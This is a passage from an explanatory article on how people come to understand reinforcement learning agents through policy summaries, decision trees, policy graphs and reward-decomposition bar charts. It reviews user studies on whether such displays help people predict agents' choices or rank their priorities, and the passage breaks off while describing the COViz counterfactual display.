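In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described comparing new cases with the examples, and they predicted better with the imitation summary, which was designed for that. This supports matching summaries to how people reason, but some of the advantage may have come from seeing more varied examples. The imitation summary had 12 separate states, while the other had short runs of three consecutive states, which were probably more alike.

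In the grid, the choice of summary made no difference to how well people predicted the agent's actions, but the way they reasoned did. Those who described inferring the agent's goal predicted 66 per cent of actions correctly, against 27 per cent for those who described imitation, although most answers were too vague to classify. Some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though they had been told that it responded only to colour. A selection method that matches how someone reasons can still fail if that person looks at the wrong features.

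### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find it. They ran each agent through 50 episodes in simple grid worlds, used a program to describe every observation and action in words, and had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, summarise the agent's policy. According to one summary, an agent with a narrow field of view moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the wall on its right.

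Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning wrote their own summaries after watching videos of the agents. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82 per cent of the model's points. Every student who reviewed the model's claim that an agent frequently checked for walls rejected it.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred the text summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, the text gave no significant advantage on any of the three questions.

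Some participants praised the text for explaining *why* the agent acted. The published algorithm gives the language model a record of what the agent saw, what it did and how much reward it had collected, but no Q-values. Any reason in the summary is therefore a guess from behaviour, like a viewer's guess from a clip. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible explanations of this kind can increase trust in an agent even when they are not based on how it makes decisions.

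### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Unlike a handful of clips, a model of the policy can predict the agent's action in every state. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that leads to an action. Researchers train the tree to reproduce the agent's choices. The tree's fidelity is how closely its choices match the agent's.

Lage and colleagues report one such figure for an HIV simulator. To run one of their methods, they sorted the simulator's states into 100 groups with similar blood measurements. A 100-row table listing the most common action in each group would match the treatment policy more than 95 per cent of the time. They report the figure in a footnote as a check on the grouping, so it is weaker evidence than a test designed to measure fidelity in new situations.

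A person with such a table can look up what the agent will probably do, but may struggle to remember the table or see a pattern in it. A five-row table would be easier to understand but would probably predict less well. Admoni and colleagues cite this trade-off between accuracy and readability as a limitation of simplified models in general.

A global explanation with high fidelity can also miss the decisions that matter most. Suppose the racing agent from the first section meets 100 roads. On 95 there is no risk of a crash, and it drives straight on. On the other five, driving straight on has a one-in-two chance of a crash, so it swerves. The rule "always drive straight on" has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but it leaves out every swerve the agent makes to avoid a crash.

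VIPER, a method that Milani and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by favouring critical states when it chooses training examples. It measures how critical a state is by subtracting the Q-value of the worst action there from the state's value. For an agent that always takes the best action, this difference is the HIGHLIGHTS importance score. In the racing example, the difference is about 1.5 points on a clear road and 11.5 on a dangerous one. If VIPER drew roads in proportion to this difference, dangerous ones would make up about 28 per cent of the training examples instead of 5 per cent, and a tree that ignored them would do badly.

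*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced abstract policy graphs, which also show how the agent moves from one kind of situation to another. Each node is a group of states, and the arrows show which groups tend to follow which. The algorithm starts with all states in one group and repeatedly splits groups by the features that matter most to the policy. It needs the policy, its learned values and a record of the agent's moves.

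The splits also show which features matter within each group, so the graph partly explains an action. For example, it might show that the racing agent's choice depends on its distance from an obstacle. But it wouldn't show whether the agent responds to that distance because of the crash penalty or because the obstacle blocks the shortest route.

Milani and colleagues stress that a simplified model is not the original policy. A decision tree learns only from states that came up during training, so it may be wrong in new ones. When the tree and the agent choose different actions, the tree's tests can't explain the agent's choice. Even when they choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

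### Several agents

Agents that work in teams are harder to summarise, because they can finish their tasks in different orders. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied agents that each see only their own surroundings and choose their own actions. They summarise one episode with a Hasse diagram, a graph in which each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it. An arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second. If no path connects two tasks, the agents' records don't show which came first.

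In the largest settings of four test environments, the diagrams averaged 7 to 20 nodes, while abstract policy graphs for the same teams had 265 to 1,274. The comparison favours the diagrams because each covers one episode, while the graphs cover 100. In the search-and-rescue setting with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. At 8 nodes each, they would total 800, more than the 534 in the policy graphs.

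Twenty people answered questions such as which robots could complete a task and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the diagrams and 3.1 with the policy graphs, a statistically significant difference. But they rated the diagrams higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. The display showed the three most common plans from 100 episodes, with the likelihood of each. If every episode followed a different plan, those three would cover only 3 per cent of the episodes.

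Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't explain single decisions, so they added written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers from an older method. A typical answer is that agents 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and that they may also need task B. An operator can learn from this what has to happen first, but not what reward the agents expected from task C or what they gave up to do it.

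### Several objectives

An agent with several goals can also learn a set of policies instead of one. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a user often chooses from a Pareto set, in which no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. The maze agent's two policies from the previous section could belong to such a set. The old policy's expected totals are 60 pills and 1 ghost, and the retrained policy's are 70 pills and 0.2 ghosts.

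*TREX* (2026) says that users typically choose by looking at these totals. It describes a method by Osika and colleagues that also takes into account how the policies behave, but argues that existing summaries give little insight into the behaviour behind a trade-off. It proposes explaining trade-offs through trajectories, stretches of the agent's own play.

If the discounting is the same, a policy's expected total for each objective is its reward breakdown at the start of the game, averaged over the possible starting positions, so it has the same weakness as any other breakdown. The totals show that the retrained policy gets 10 more pills and 0.8 fewer ghosts on average, but not in which situations it gives up ghosts for pills. It might ignore every distant ghost, or it might chase ghosts normally until only a few pills are left and then stop.

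### Averaging breakdowns over many states

A designer who wants reasons as well as an overview can't get them by averaging the breakdowns from every state the agent visits. Averaging the bars shows how much of each reward the agent expects, which is high for any plentiful reward, even one that doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the designer averages the differences between actions instead, gains in some states cancel losses in others.

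At the maze agent's first fork, early in the level, the differences in favour of the chosen action were +8 for pills and −6 for ghosts. At the second fork, near the end, they were −2 for pills and +6 for ghosts. The averages are +3 for pills and 0 for ghosts. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that ghosts don't affect the agent's choices, although the agent chose its action at the second fork because of the ghost difference.

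The influence measure of MacGlashan and colleagues avoids this cancellation because it ignores the sign. It applies to actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joints. In symbols, its comparison of the agent's values with and without component *c* is:

$$I_c(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,a)\big\|$$

The symbol ∇<sub>a</sub> stands for the slope, or how quickly a value changes as the agent changes its action slightly. *Q*<sub>¬c</sub> is the total without component *c*, λ is the size of a training step, and the double bars mean that only the length of the difference counts. Since *Q*<sub>¬c</sub> equals *Q* − *Q*<sub>c</sub>, the slope of the total cancels:

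$$I_c(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)\big\|$$

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its Q-value, including its reward weight, changes with the action. It works like an RDX between the chosen action and a nearly identical one. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the total, so the shares add up to 100 per cent.

A share of 50 per cent is already very high. If the agent has found the best action, and that action isn't at the limit of its range, a small change to it can't improve the total, so the components' slopes add up to zero. No component can then have more than half the influence, because the others have to cancel its slope. With only two components, each would have exactly half in every state, however different their bars were. Real agents only approximate this balance.

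### What the lander's averages show

MacGlashan and colleagues averaged the shares over ten training runs of the lander. The crash penalty's influence fell as training went on, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large share throughout. They took that large share as a sign that the agents might rely too heavily on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the MSX at individual decisions in a few states, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one algorithm or on those states.

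Several other components never had much influence. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these may be unnecessary, or may need more attention from the designer. The average doesn't show which, because a component that never matters and one that matters a great deal on only a few steps could both have a small share.

### Two moments in the walker's run

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of each reward at every step of a single run of the two-legged walker on its obstacle course. For most of the run, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, until it steadied itself, and again when it got stuck at an obstacle, because the agent would rather stand still than fall over.

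The table uses an invented example to show how averaging would affect the first of these moments. It gives the slope of each component as the robot pushes harder forward. On flat ground, pushing harder brings more progress but takes more effort and slightly raises the risk of a fall. At the edge of the pit, the robot is braking, so pushing forward would save effort but greatly increase the risk.

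| Moment | Progress | Effort | Falling | Falling's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | +6 | −4 | −2 | 17% |
| Edge of the pit | +6 | +2 | −8 | 50% |

If the robot spends 98 steps on flat ground and two at the edge of the pit, the penalty for falling has an average share of 17.3 per cent. Without the pit, the average would be 16.7 per cent. The two averages are nearly the same, and from either one a designer could conclude that progress and effort matter more. But if the designer removed the penalty, the robot would have much less reason to brake at the pit.

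The averages would still be a good guide to how the robot walks on flat ground, where it spends nearly all its time. Someone who saw only a single breakdown from the edge of the pit might wrongly expect the robot to always be cautious.

Plotting the shares step by step reveals such moments but doesn't fully explain them. At the pit, the penalty for falling probably gained influence because the danger grew. When the robot was stuck, the reward for progress probably lost influence because no small change in its movements would have moved it forward. Since a share of the total rises in both cases, the designer would need the original slopes to tell them apart, or a breakdown of the step where the robot was stuck that compares standing still with trying to climb over the obstacle.

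## Can people work out an agent's preferences from a handful of breakdowns?

The designer of a walking robot can plot every step of a run, but most people who want to understand an agent will see only a few charts. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) explained an agent's decisions one at a time, hoping that the separate explanations would add up to an understanding of its whole policy. The article is a longer account of an experiment they first described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

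### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. It had to attack a friendly or enemy object in one of them, such as a fort, a town or another tank. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. In its first decision, it destroyed an enemy fort, which earned 21 points for the damage and 100 for the destruction. The researchers split the reward into six components, such as damage to friendly forts and destruction of enemy forts.

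The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course on AI. Of the participants, 97 had already played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Each person saw one of four displays.

| Group | What participants saw after each decision |
|---|---|
| Control | The agent's action and its effect on the game and the score |
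| Saliency | The same, with saliency maps |
| Rewards | The same as the control group, with reward bars for every action |
| Everything | Both the maps and the bars |

To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much the agent's forecast changed. The brighter an object was on the map, the more the forecast depended on it.

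At each of 14 decisions, participants first saw only the game map. They clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and explained why. Then they saw what the agent did, with the explanation for their group. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

Anderson and colleagues marked these descriptions against four ideas, each worth 25 per cent: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and deducted a little for mistakes. The table gives the results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

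| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Everything scored higher than control | 0.005 |
| People who saw bars scored higher than people who didn't | 0.012 |
| People who saw maps scored higher than people who didn't | 0.086 |

Only the group with both displays did significantly better than the control group. The second row combines the Rewards and Everything groups, so some of the advantage of the bars may come from people who also had the maps.

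The two displays drew attention to different things. Thirty-six of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score had seen reward bars, and so had 9 of the 13 who wrote that it was looking ahead to future rewards. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen saliency maps.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, so a person who wrote that the agent cared about its future score might have been repeating the instructions. Recognising that the agent tried to maximise its score was worth a quarter of the marks.

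### The agent's unfounded fear

Eight participants noticed that the bars for harming allies were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Yet the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other target. It had learned with Sarsa, so its forecasts still included the random attacks it had made on allies during training. The researchers called this "paranoia". All eight participants had seen reward bars. If the study's four groups were about the same size, they were roughly one in eight of the participants who saw the bars.

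These participants found a real fault in the agent's forecasts that people who only watched the game were unlikely to find. One of them thought the agent was afraid of reaching a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to badly damage its own side.

The participant with the highest description score went further, saying that the agent gave so much weight to possible damage to its allies that it came to see its own destruction as a benefit. On this account, the agent attacked the largest and healthiest base because that base would damage it the most. This is impressive reasoning from a few charts, but it attributes the long negative bars to a heavy *weight* on allies. In fact, the learning method had inflated the expected number of attacks on friends. An agent with accurate forecasts and a much larger penalty for each attack could have produced the same bars.

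### Predicting the next attack

Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision. Their predictions therefore show whether earlier explanations helped them in a new state, as a general understanding of the agent should. Random guessing among the four quadrants would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

| Decisions | Prediction results |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75 per cent of the control group were right |
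| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group did best and the Everything group did worst |
| 4 | 77 per cent of all participants were wrong |
| 10 and 12 | Every group did worse than guessing |

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, but participants may still have learned something. The decisions varied greatly in difficulty, and everyone saw the same ones, so hard decisions late in the session could have hidden some improvement. Fourteen examples may also be too few.

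At decision 10, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone in the Rewards group got this wrong. The agent's choice depended heavily on its own health, and reward bars don't show which features of the state a forecast depends on. A few people in the Everything group found the answer by combining the bars with the maps, which showed that health mattered.

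Decision 4 gives more encouraging evidence that reward bars help people predict the agent's actions. Most people expected the agent to attack a weak enemy tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Of the 19 people who predicted the attack on the fort, about 13 had seen reward bars. (The figure of 19 does not quite fit the 77 per cent in the table, which implies about 28 correct answers.) One of them reasoned that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank, a conclusion about reward weights that carried over to a new state. But if half of all participants saw bars, at least 13 of the 19 would have seen them by chance about one time in twelve.

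More information sometimes made predictions worse. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and some people in the control group predicted this by assuming that it would choose the weakest. One participant in the Everything group considered the agent's own health, which side each object was on and a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target. At every decision, the extra time the Everything group took was more than the extra time for the maps and the extra time for the bars combined. The group also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

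### Ranking priorities on a highway and in a maze

Septon and colleagues gave participants an easier task than predicting an agent's actions. Participants judged which of two rewards mattered more to the agent, or whether both mattered equally, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

The researchers recruited 164 people online for each of two experiments. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 127 in the highway experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment. Each person saw eight states for each highway agent or five for each Pacman agent, in one of four forms.

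| | States sampled from ordinary play | States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | Video clips | Video clips |
| With reward bars | Still images | Still images |

In both experiments, each group that saw reward bars ranked the agents' priorities significantly better than each group that did not. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped people more than ordinary clips in Pacman, but not on the highway. When people had reward bars, using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the states made no significant difference overall.

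Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. Their example is a driving agent called Fast and Furious, which received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. The table shows participants' success rates for this agent with 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

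| What participants saw | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| Ordinary states with bars | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Ordinary clips | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |

The intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably. A rough estimate from their widths puts the benefit of HIGHLIGHTS at 0.11, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.28, so the true benefit could easily be zero. The researchers also picked out this agent after finding no overall difference, and among seven agents, one or two would probably show a gap this large by chance. The evidence that the bars themselves helped with Fast and Furious is much stronger.

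The bars helped less with the Blue Ghost agent in Pacman. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS states with bars, 31 per cent correctly judged that the agent preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars. The figures for ordinary states were 20 per cent with bars and 12 per cent without. The agent's bars for the two rewards were nearly the same height, and participants couldn't see how many events were behind them.

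### Why a few charts can be enough for a ranking

Participants saw more than one breakdown, and the questions were about the same rewards that labeled the bars. A person could answer most of them by looking through the charts and noting which bar was usually taller. The results are therefore compatible with the argument that a single breakdown doesn't show an agent's general preferences.

People can judge an agent's preferences much better from several charts than from one. Suppose the pill bar is taller than the ghost bar in 80 per cent of the states that the invented maze agent meets. An observer who sees one randomly chosen chart has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the usual order. An observer who sees five and goes with the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time, because an occasional chart from the end of a level, where few pills are left, is less likely to mislead them.

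However, the observer has only learned which reward the agent usually expects more of, not what it would give up to get it. The Pacman charts made this especially hard to judge because they showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so nobody could calculate how the expected rewards differed between actions. One participant explained that the graph clearly showed a preference for normal pills because ghosts took up only a small part of it. That is a sensible answer, but the reward with the tallest bar may not be the reason the agent chose that action.

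HRA's inflated bars may also have made the highway charts easier to rank. The ranking that counted as correct was the order of the reward weights, and the inflated bars tend to be taller for rewards with larger weights. Accurate bars would have been better forecasts but might have made that order harder to work out.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, suggesting that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. That would explain why the choice of states people saw mattered so little.

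### What counts as the right answer?

Researchers have to decide what an agent prefers before they can mark people's answers about its preferences. Septon and colleagues used reward weights for the highway agents, but Q-values and observed play for the Pacman agents. Marking the answers about the Pacman agents by reward weights instead would give very different results.

| Agent | Order by reward per event | Order that counted as correct |
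|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power Pill | Power pills, ghosts, normal pills | Power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally |
| Blue Ghost | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

Each agent has three pairs of rewards to compare, which makes nine answers in total. Five of these would change if the reward table replaced the researchers' answer key. A participant with a perfect score under the researchers' key would then get only four right, without having misunderstood anything about how the agents played.

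The researchers had good reason not to use the reward table for Pacman, but their solution is partly circular, because they used Q-values to help decide the right answers and then tested whether people who saw Q-values could find those answers. The result shows that a person can get roughly the same ranking from five charts that the researchers got from many charts and a lot of play. It is weaker evidence that the ranking describes what the agent does, especially because the HRA forecasts were inflated.

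The highway answers avoid this circularity, but a good observer could still be marked wrong. Suppose Fast and Furious quickly reaches its top speed and then spends most of a clip changing lanes. Someone who watches the clip and says that it cares more about changing lanes has described its behaviour correctly, but the reward table gives 8 points for speed and 5 for lanes. This may be one reason the groups without bars had success rates below a third, but the intervals are wide enough that it could also be chance.

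The strategy-game study used yet another standard, scoring descriptions against four ideas about what the designers *wanted* the agent to do. Two researchers tested the marking scheme, one of whom had helped to design the agent. They agreed on about 90 per cent of the answers they both marked, which shows that the scheme was clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the agent followed the four ideas. One idea was that the agent prefers large, healthy targets, but at decisions 10 and 12 it passed over the strongest of several similar enemies. A participant who gave this idea as an answer could have earned full marks for it and still predicted those attacks wrongly.

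The answer to a question such as "does the agent care more about pills or ghosts?" depends on whether it means the reward weights, the rewards the agent expects or its usual behaviour. For usual behaviour, the best standard is a record of what the agent does in new states where the two rewards conflict. The invented maze agent gives up 0.3 ghosts only for more than 6 extra pills. If a tester set up four forks with 3, 5, 7 and 9 extra pills on the left, the agent would go right at the first two and left at the others. Someone who had learned from the charts that it "prefers pills" would predict left every time and be right at only two of the four, the same score that random guessing would get on average.

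### Still images, videos and saliency maps

In the highway and Pacman experiments, the groups with and without bars also saw different formats. People with bars saw still images, while the others saw clips that included the ten states before and the ten after each chosen state. Septon and colleagues used stills because a bar chart applies to one state and takes some time to read. As a result, no group saw stills without bars or clips with bars.

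The bars probably account for most of the advantage. A still image of a car on a highway gives little indication of whether the driver likes to change lanes, so removing the video should have made the task harder. But a still also gives people time to think and removes irrelevant movement. The experiments compared stills with bars to video clips, so they can't separate these effects, and the effect of the bars alone could be larger or smaller than the measured advantage.

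An earlier experiment also used video, but with saliency maps as the local explanation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people five clips of each of three Pacman agents. One agent had learned from the ordinary game score, one received rewards only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. Some participants saw states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen, while others saw states sampled from ordinary play. Half of each group also saw the saliency maps, as green highlights on the video.

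Participants named up to three objects they thought were most important to each agent's strategy. They also judged which agent in each pair was the better player, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

| What participants saw | Better player chosen | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
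| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Here the choice of states mattered more than the local explanation, the opposite of what Septon and colleagues found. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with or without the maps, and it helped people without maps choose the better player. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either task, although people who saw the maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088).

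The maps did not improve the object scores, even though the scoring seemed to favour them. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents chose the correct answers before the study began. For the power-pill agent, a participant gained a point for picking power pills or Pacman itself, and lost a point for picking anything else. Pacman counted because the agents relied mostly on the area around it, which the maps showed. A display that contains what the test asks about therefore helps only if people can also read it.

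Many participants couldn't work out the agent's preferences, or didn't try. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their object choices mentioned the green highlights. Some people in the pilot studies thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already warned that researchers often used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents without testing whether the maps were useful for this.

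A reward bar needs less interpretation than a map, because its label names something the agent expects to gain or lose. This may well be why bars helped where maps had not. But the two experiments also differed in their questions, in some of their agents and in whether people saw videos or stills. Huber and colleagues suspected that the highlights were hard to follow in videos, so their maps might have helped more on stills.

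### Feeling that one understands

People can also overestimate how well they understand a model after seeing local explanations. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model that predicted whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. The model did not use reinforcement learning, and the explanations were SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. But the participants faced a similar problem, since they had to work out how the whole model behaved from explanations of single cases.

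The researchers borrowed their method from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who had found that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices until they have to explain how the devices work. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call and recruited another 107 online. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with each input coloured according to its effect on the prediction. They could load more requests or invent their own. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw which answers they had got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

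| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After exploring the explanations, participants on average rated their understanding above 4, the rating for thinking they understood the relative importance of the inputs. They then answered eight questions. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Participants had therefore learned something, but less than they thought. After seeing their results, 63 per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

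The online group ended with a lower rating than it had before seeing any explanations. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the drop doesn't show that they did harm. Some people may also have underrated themselves after a disappointing score.

Chromik and colleagues asked six of the supervised participants to think aloud. These participants often built rules from a few striking cases and struggled to tell when an unusual case should change the rule. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, but missed that another input, such as gender, also affected those predictions. Reward bars simply add up, whereas the loan model's inputs interact, so a single breakdown should be easier to read correctly than a row of SHAP values. But it is no easier to get from single cases to a general rule. An observer would make the same kind of mistake by concluding from three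 charts from the start of a level that the maze agent always puts pills first.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy for the driving agents. In the highway task, people who saw reward bars ranked the agents' priorities more accurately than people who saw clips, but Septon and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' confidence or satisfaction. A designer who asks users whether a display helped them could therefore miss both improvements and misunderstandings.

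Testing people's predictions and showing them the results is more reliable, and it can also teach them how much they know. In the loan study, 85 per cent of the supervised participants and 69 per cent of the online ones agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their understanding. A designer could do the same with an agent by showing users a few breakdowns, asking them what the agent would do at several new forks, and then letting them watch it choose.

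## Does adding goals, outcomes or timing close the gap?

A person who has seen the maze agent's reward breakdown at one fork still has to guess what it will do at the next. Researchers have tried adding the agent's current goal, a playback of what would follow each action, and the times at which the agent expects its rewards. Any of these could make the displayed decision clearer without helping anyone predict what the agent will do in a different state.

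### Where the robot is heading

A breakdown can be hard to interpret even for the decision it covers. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated robot. It moves around a 12-metre square arena in steps of 25 centimetres. It has to visit one place on the left and one on the right, in either order, and avoid an obstacle that mainly affects the route to the left. On each step, the navigation component subtracts 10 points plus the robot's distance from each place it hasn't yet visited. The obstacle component subtracts more points the closer the robot gets to the obstacle.

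The researchers put a trained robot at the centre of the arena. Its bars slightly favoured east over west, and its obstacle bars were very low. The robot could be going to the right-hand place, away from the obstacle, as an observer might conclude, or it could take one step east and then turn back. Someone supervising a real robot would want to know which before it got close to the obstacle.

When the researchers changed the state so that the robot had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle bars became noticeably larger. Discounting may be part of the reason. The robot has to go left eventually in both states, but in the original state it can go right first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 30 steps away counts for only about 4 per cent of its undiscounted value. A low obstacle bar can therefore mean either that the robot will avoid the obstacle or that it will reach it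 later.

Rietz and colleagues split the robot's control into two levels to make its direction visible. The higher-level controller picks a point on an 11-by-11 grid as the current goal. The lower-level controller chooses the individual moves and learns its navigation and obstacle values with drQ. Its navigation penalty depends only on the distance to the current goal. This robot and the original both had a success rate of 100 per cent.

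The researchers then compared two states that differed only in the goal.

| Position of the goal | Best move | What the bars show |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the obstacle | South | Moving south avoids a larger obstacle penalty |
| With a clear path | East | Moving south is still better for the obstacle component, but loses more on navigation |

The obstacle value for moving east was ten times as large with the first goal as with the second, although the move takes the robot to the same spot and the reward weight is the same. The values differ because the robot will take a different route afterwards, which changes the expected penalties. An observer who didn't know the goal could easily take the larger bar as a sign that the robot cares more about safety.

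Showing the goal helps an observer understand the current move and predict the next few, but only the next few, because the higher-level controller learns to choose goals that the robot can reach within ten steps, or 2.5 metres. In this experiment, the controller also had a single undivided reward, so there was no breakdown to explain why it chose one goal over another, or what would make it send the robot left first instead of right.

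A tester could learn more by keeping the robot in one place, giving the lower-level controller each of the 121 grid points in turn as a goal, and recording which move it chose. This would show for which goals avoiding the obstacle outweighs getting closer, at least from that place. It would take many breakdowns, and it still wouldn't explain how the higher-level controller chooses goals.

Displaying the goal doesn't make the bars more accurate either. Rietz and colleagues found that the obstacle values in six states kept changing drastically during training, long after the robot was succeeding almost every time. If two designers stopped training at different points, they could get different explanations from robots that did the job equally well. A small obstacle bar could also mean either that the robot has learned to avoid the obstacle or that it never learned the obstacle carries a penalty.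 The researchers say that goals are not meant to solve this problem. They based their conclusions on their own reading of the charts and left a user study for later.

### Explaining a whole task at once

Explaining larger actions is another way to show what a robot is trying to do. "Move left" could be the start of a reach for any of several objects, but "pick up the object at this point" identifies one. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied reward decomposition to such actions. In one of its two tests, a simulated arm with a suction gripper picked up cubes from a table that also held bowls. The arm earned 1 point for a cube's shape and none for a bowl's, plus up to 1 point for colour, rising from red to purple.

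The table shows the component Q-values from one of their examples.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Other blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

To explain why the robot chose an object, Lu and colleagues first name the component with the highest value, which here is colour. This is the same mistake as explaining the delivery robot's route by its tall arrival bar. The chosen cube scores 0.020 lower on colour than the other blue cube and wins only because its shape value is 0.090 higher. Colour does explain why the robot preferred the chosen cube to the red one.

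The labels can also mislead. All three objects are cubes and would earn the same shape reward, yet their shape values range from 0.426 to 0.745. Lu and colleagues take a low shape value as a sign that an object is less likely to be a cube. A low value could also mean that the robot expects a poor grip or less reward from later picks, or it could be an estimation error.

Lu and colleagues also gave the values to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions about the robot's choice. Two of the differences in their published example are wrong. The shape advantage over the other blue cube should be +0.09, not −0.09, and the shape difference from the red cube should be −0.229, not −0.279. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube appears worse than the other blue cube in both respects, even though its total is higher. The answers in the example didn't repeat the sign error, but a user who asked about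 the two blue cubes could have received a fluent but false explanation.

In the grasping task, the decomposed agent made the best available choice 90.93 per cent of the time, compared with 87.64 per cent for an ordinary agent, so splitting the reward did not obviously hurt performance. Lu and colleagues argue that explaining whole actions removes the ambiguity about what the robot is aiming for, although they concede that some ambiguity remains when several objects are identical.

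The explanation is still about one table of objects. Suppose only a red cube and a purple bowl were left. If the robot gets colour points for bowls too, as the description of the rewards suggests, each would earn it 1 point straight away. An observer who had seen the robot choose a blue cube over a red one couldn't tell whether it would now pick up the cube or the bowl.

### Playing the alternative forward

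Bars give the expected reward for an action the agent rejected, but a viewer may find it hard to picture what that action would have led to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, developed a display called COViz that shows it. On the simulated highway, it works as follows:

1. In each state the agent reaches, find its best and second-best actions.
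2. Force the agent to take the second-best action, then let it drive as usual and record the next seven steps.
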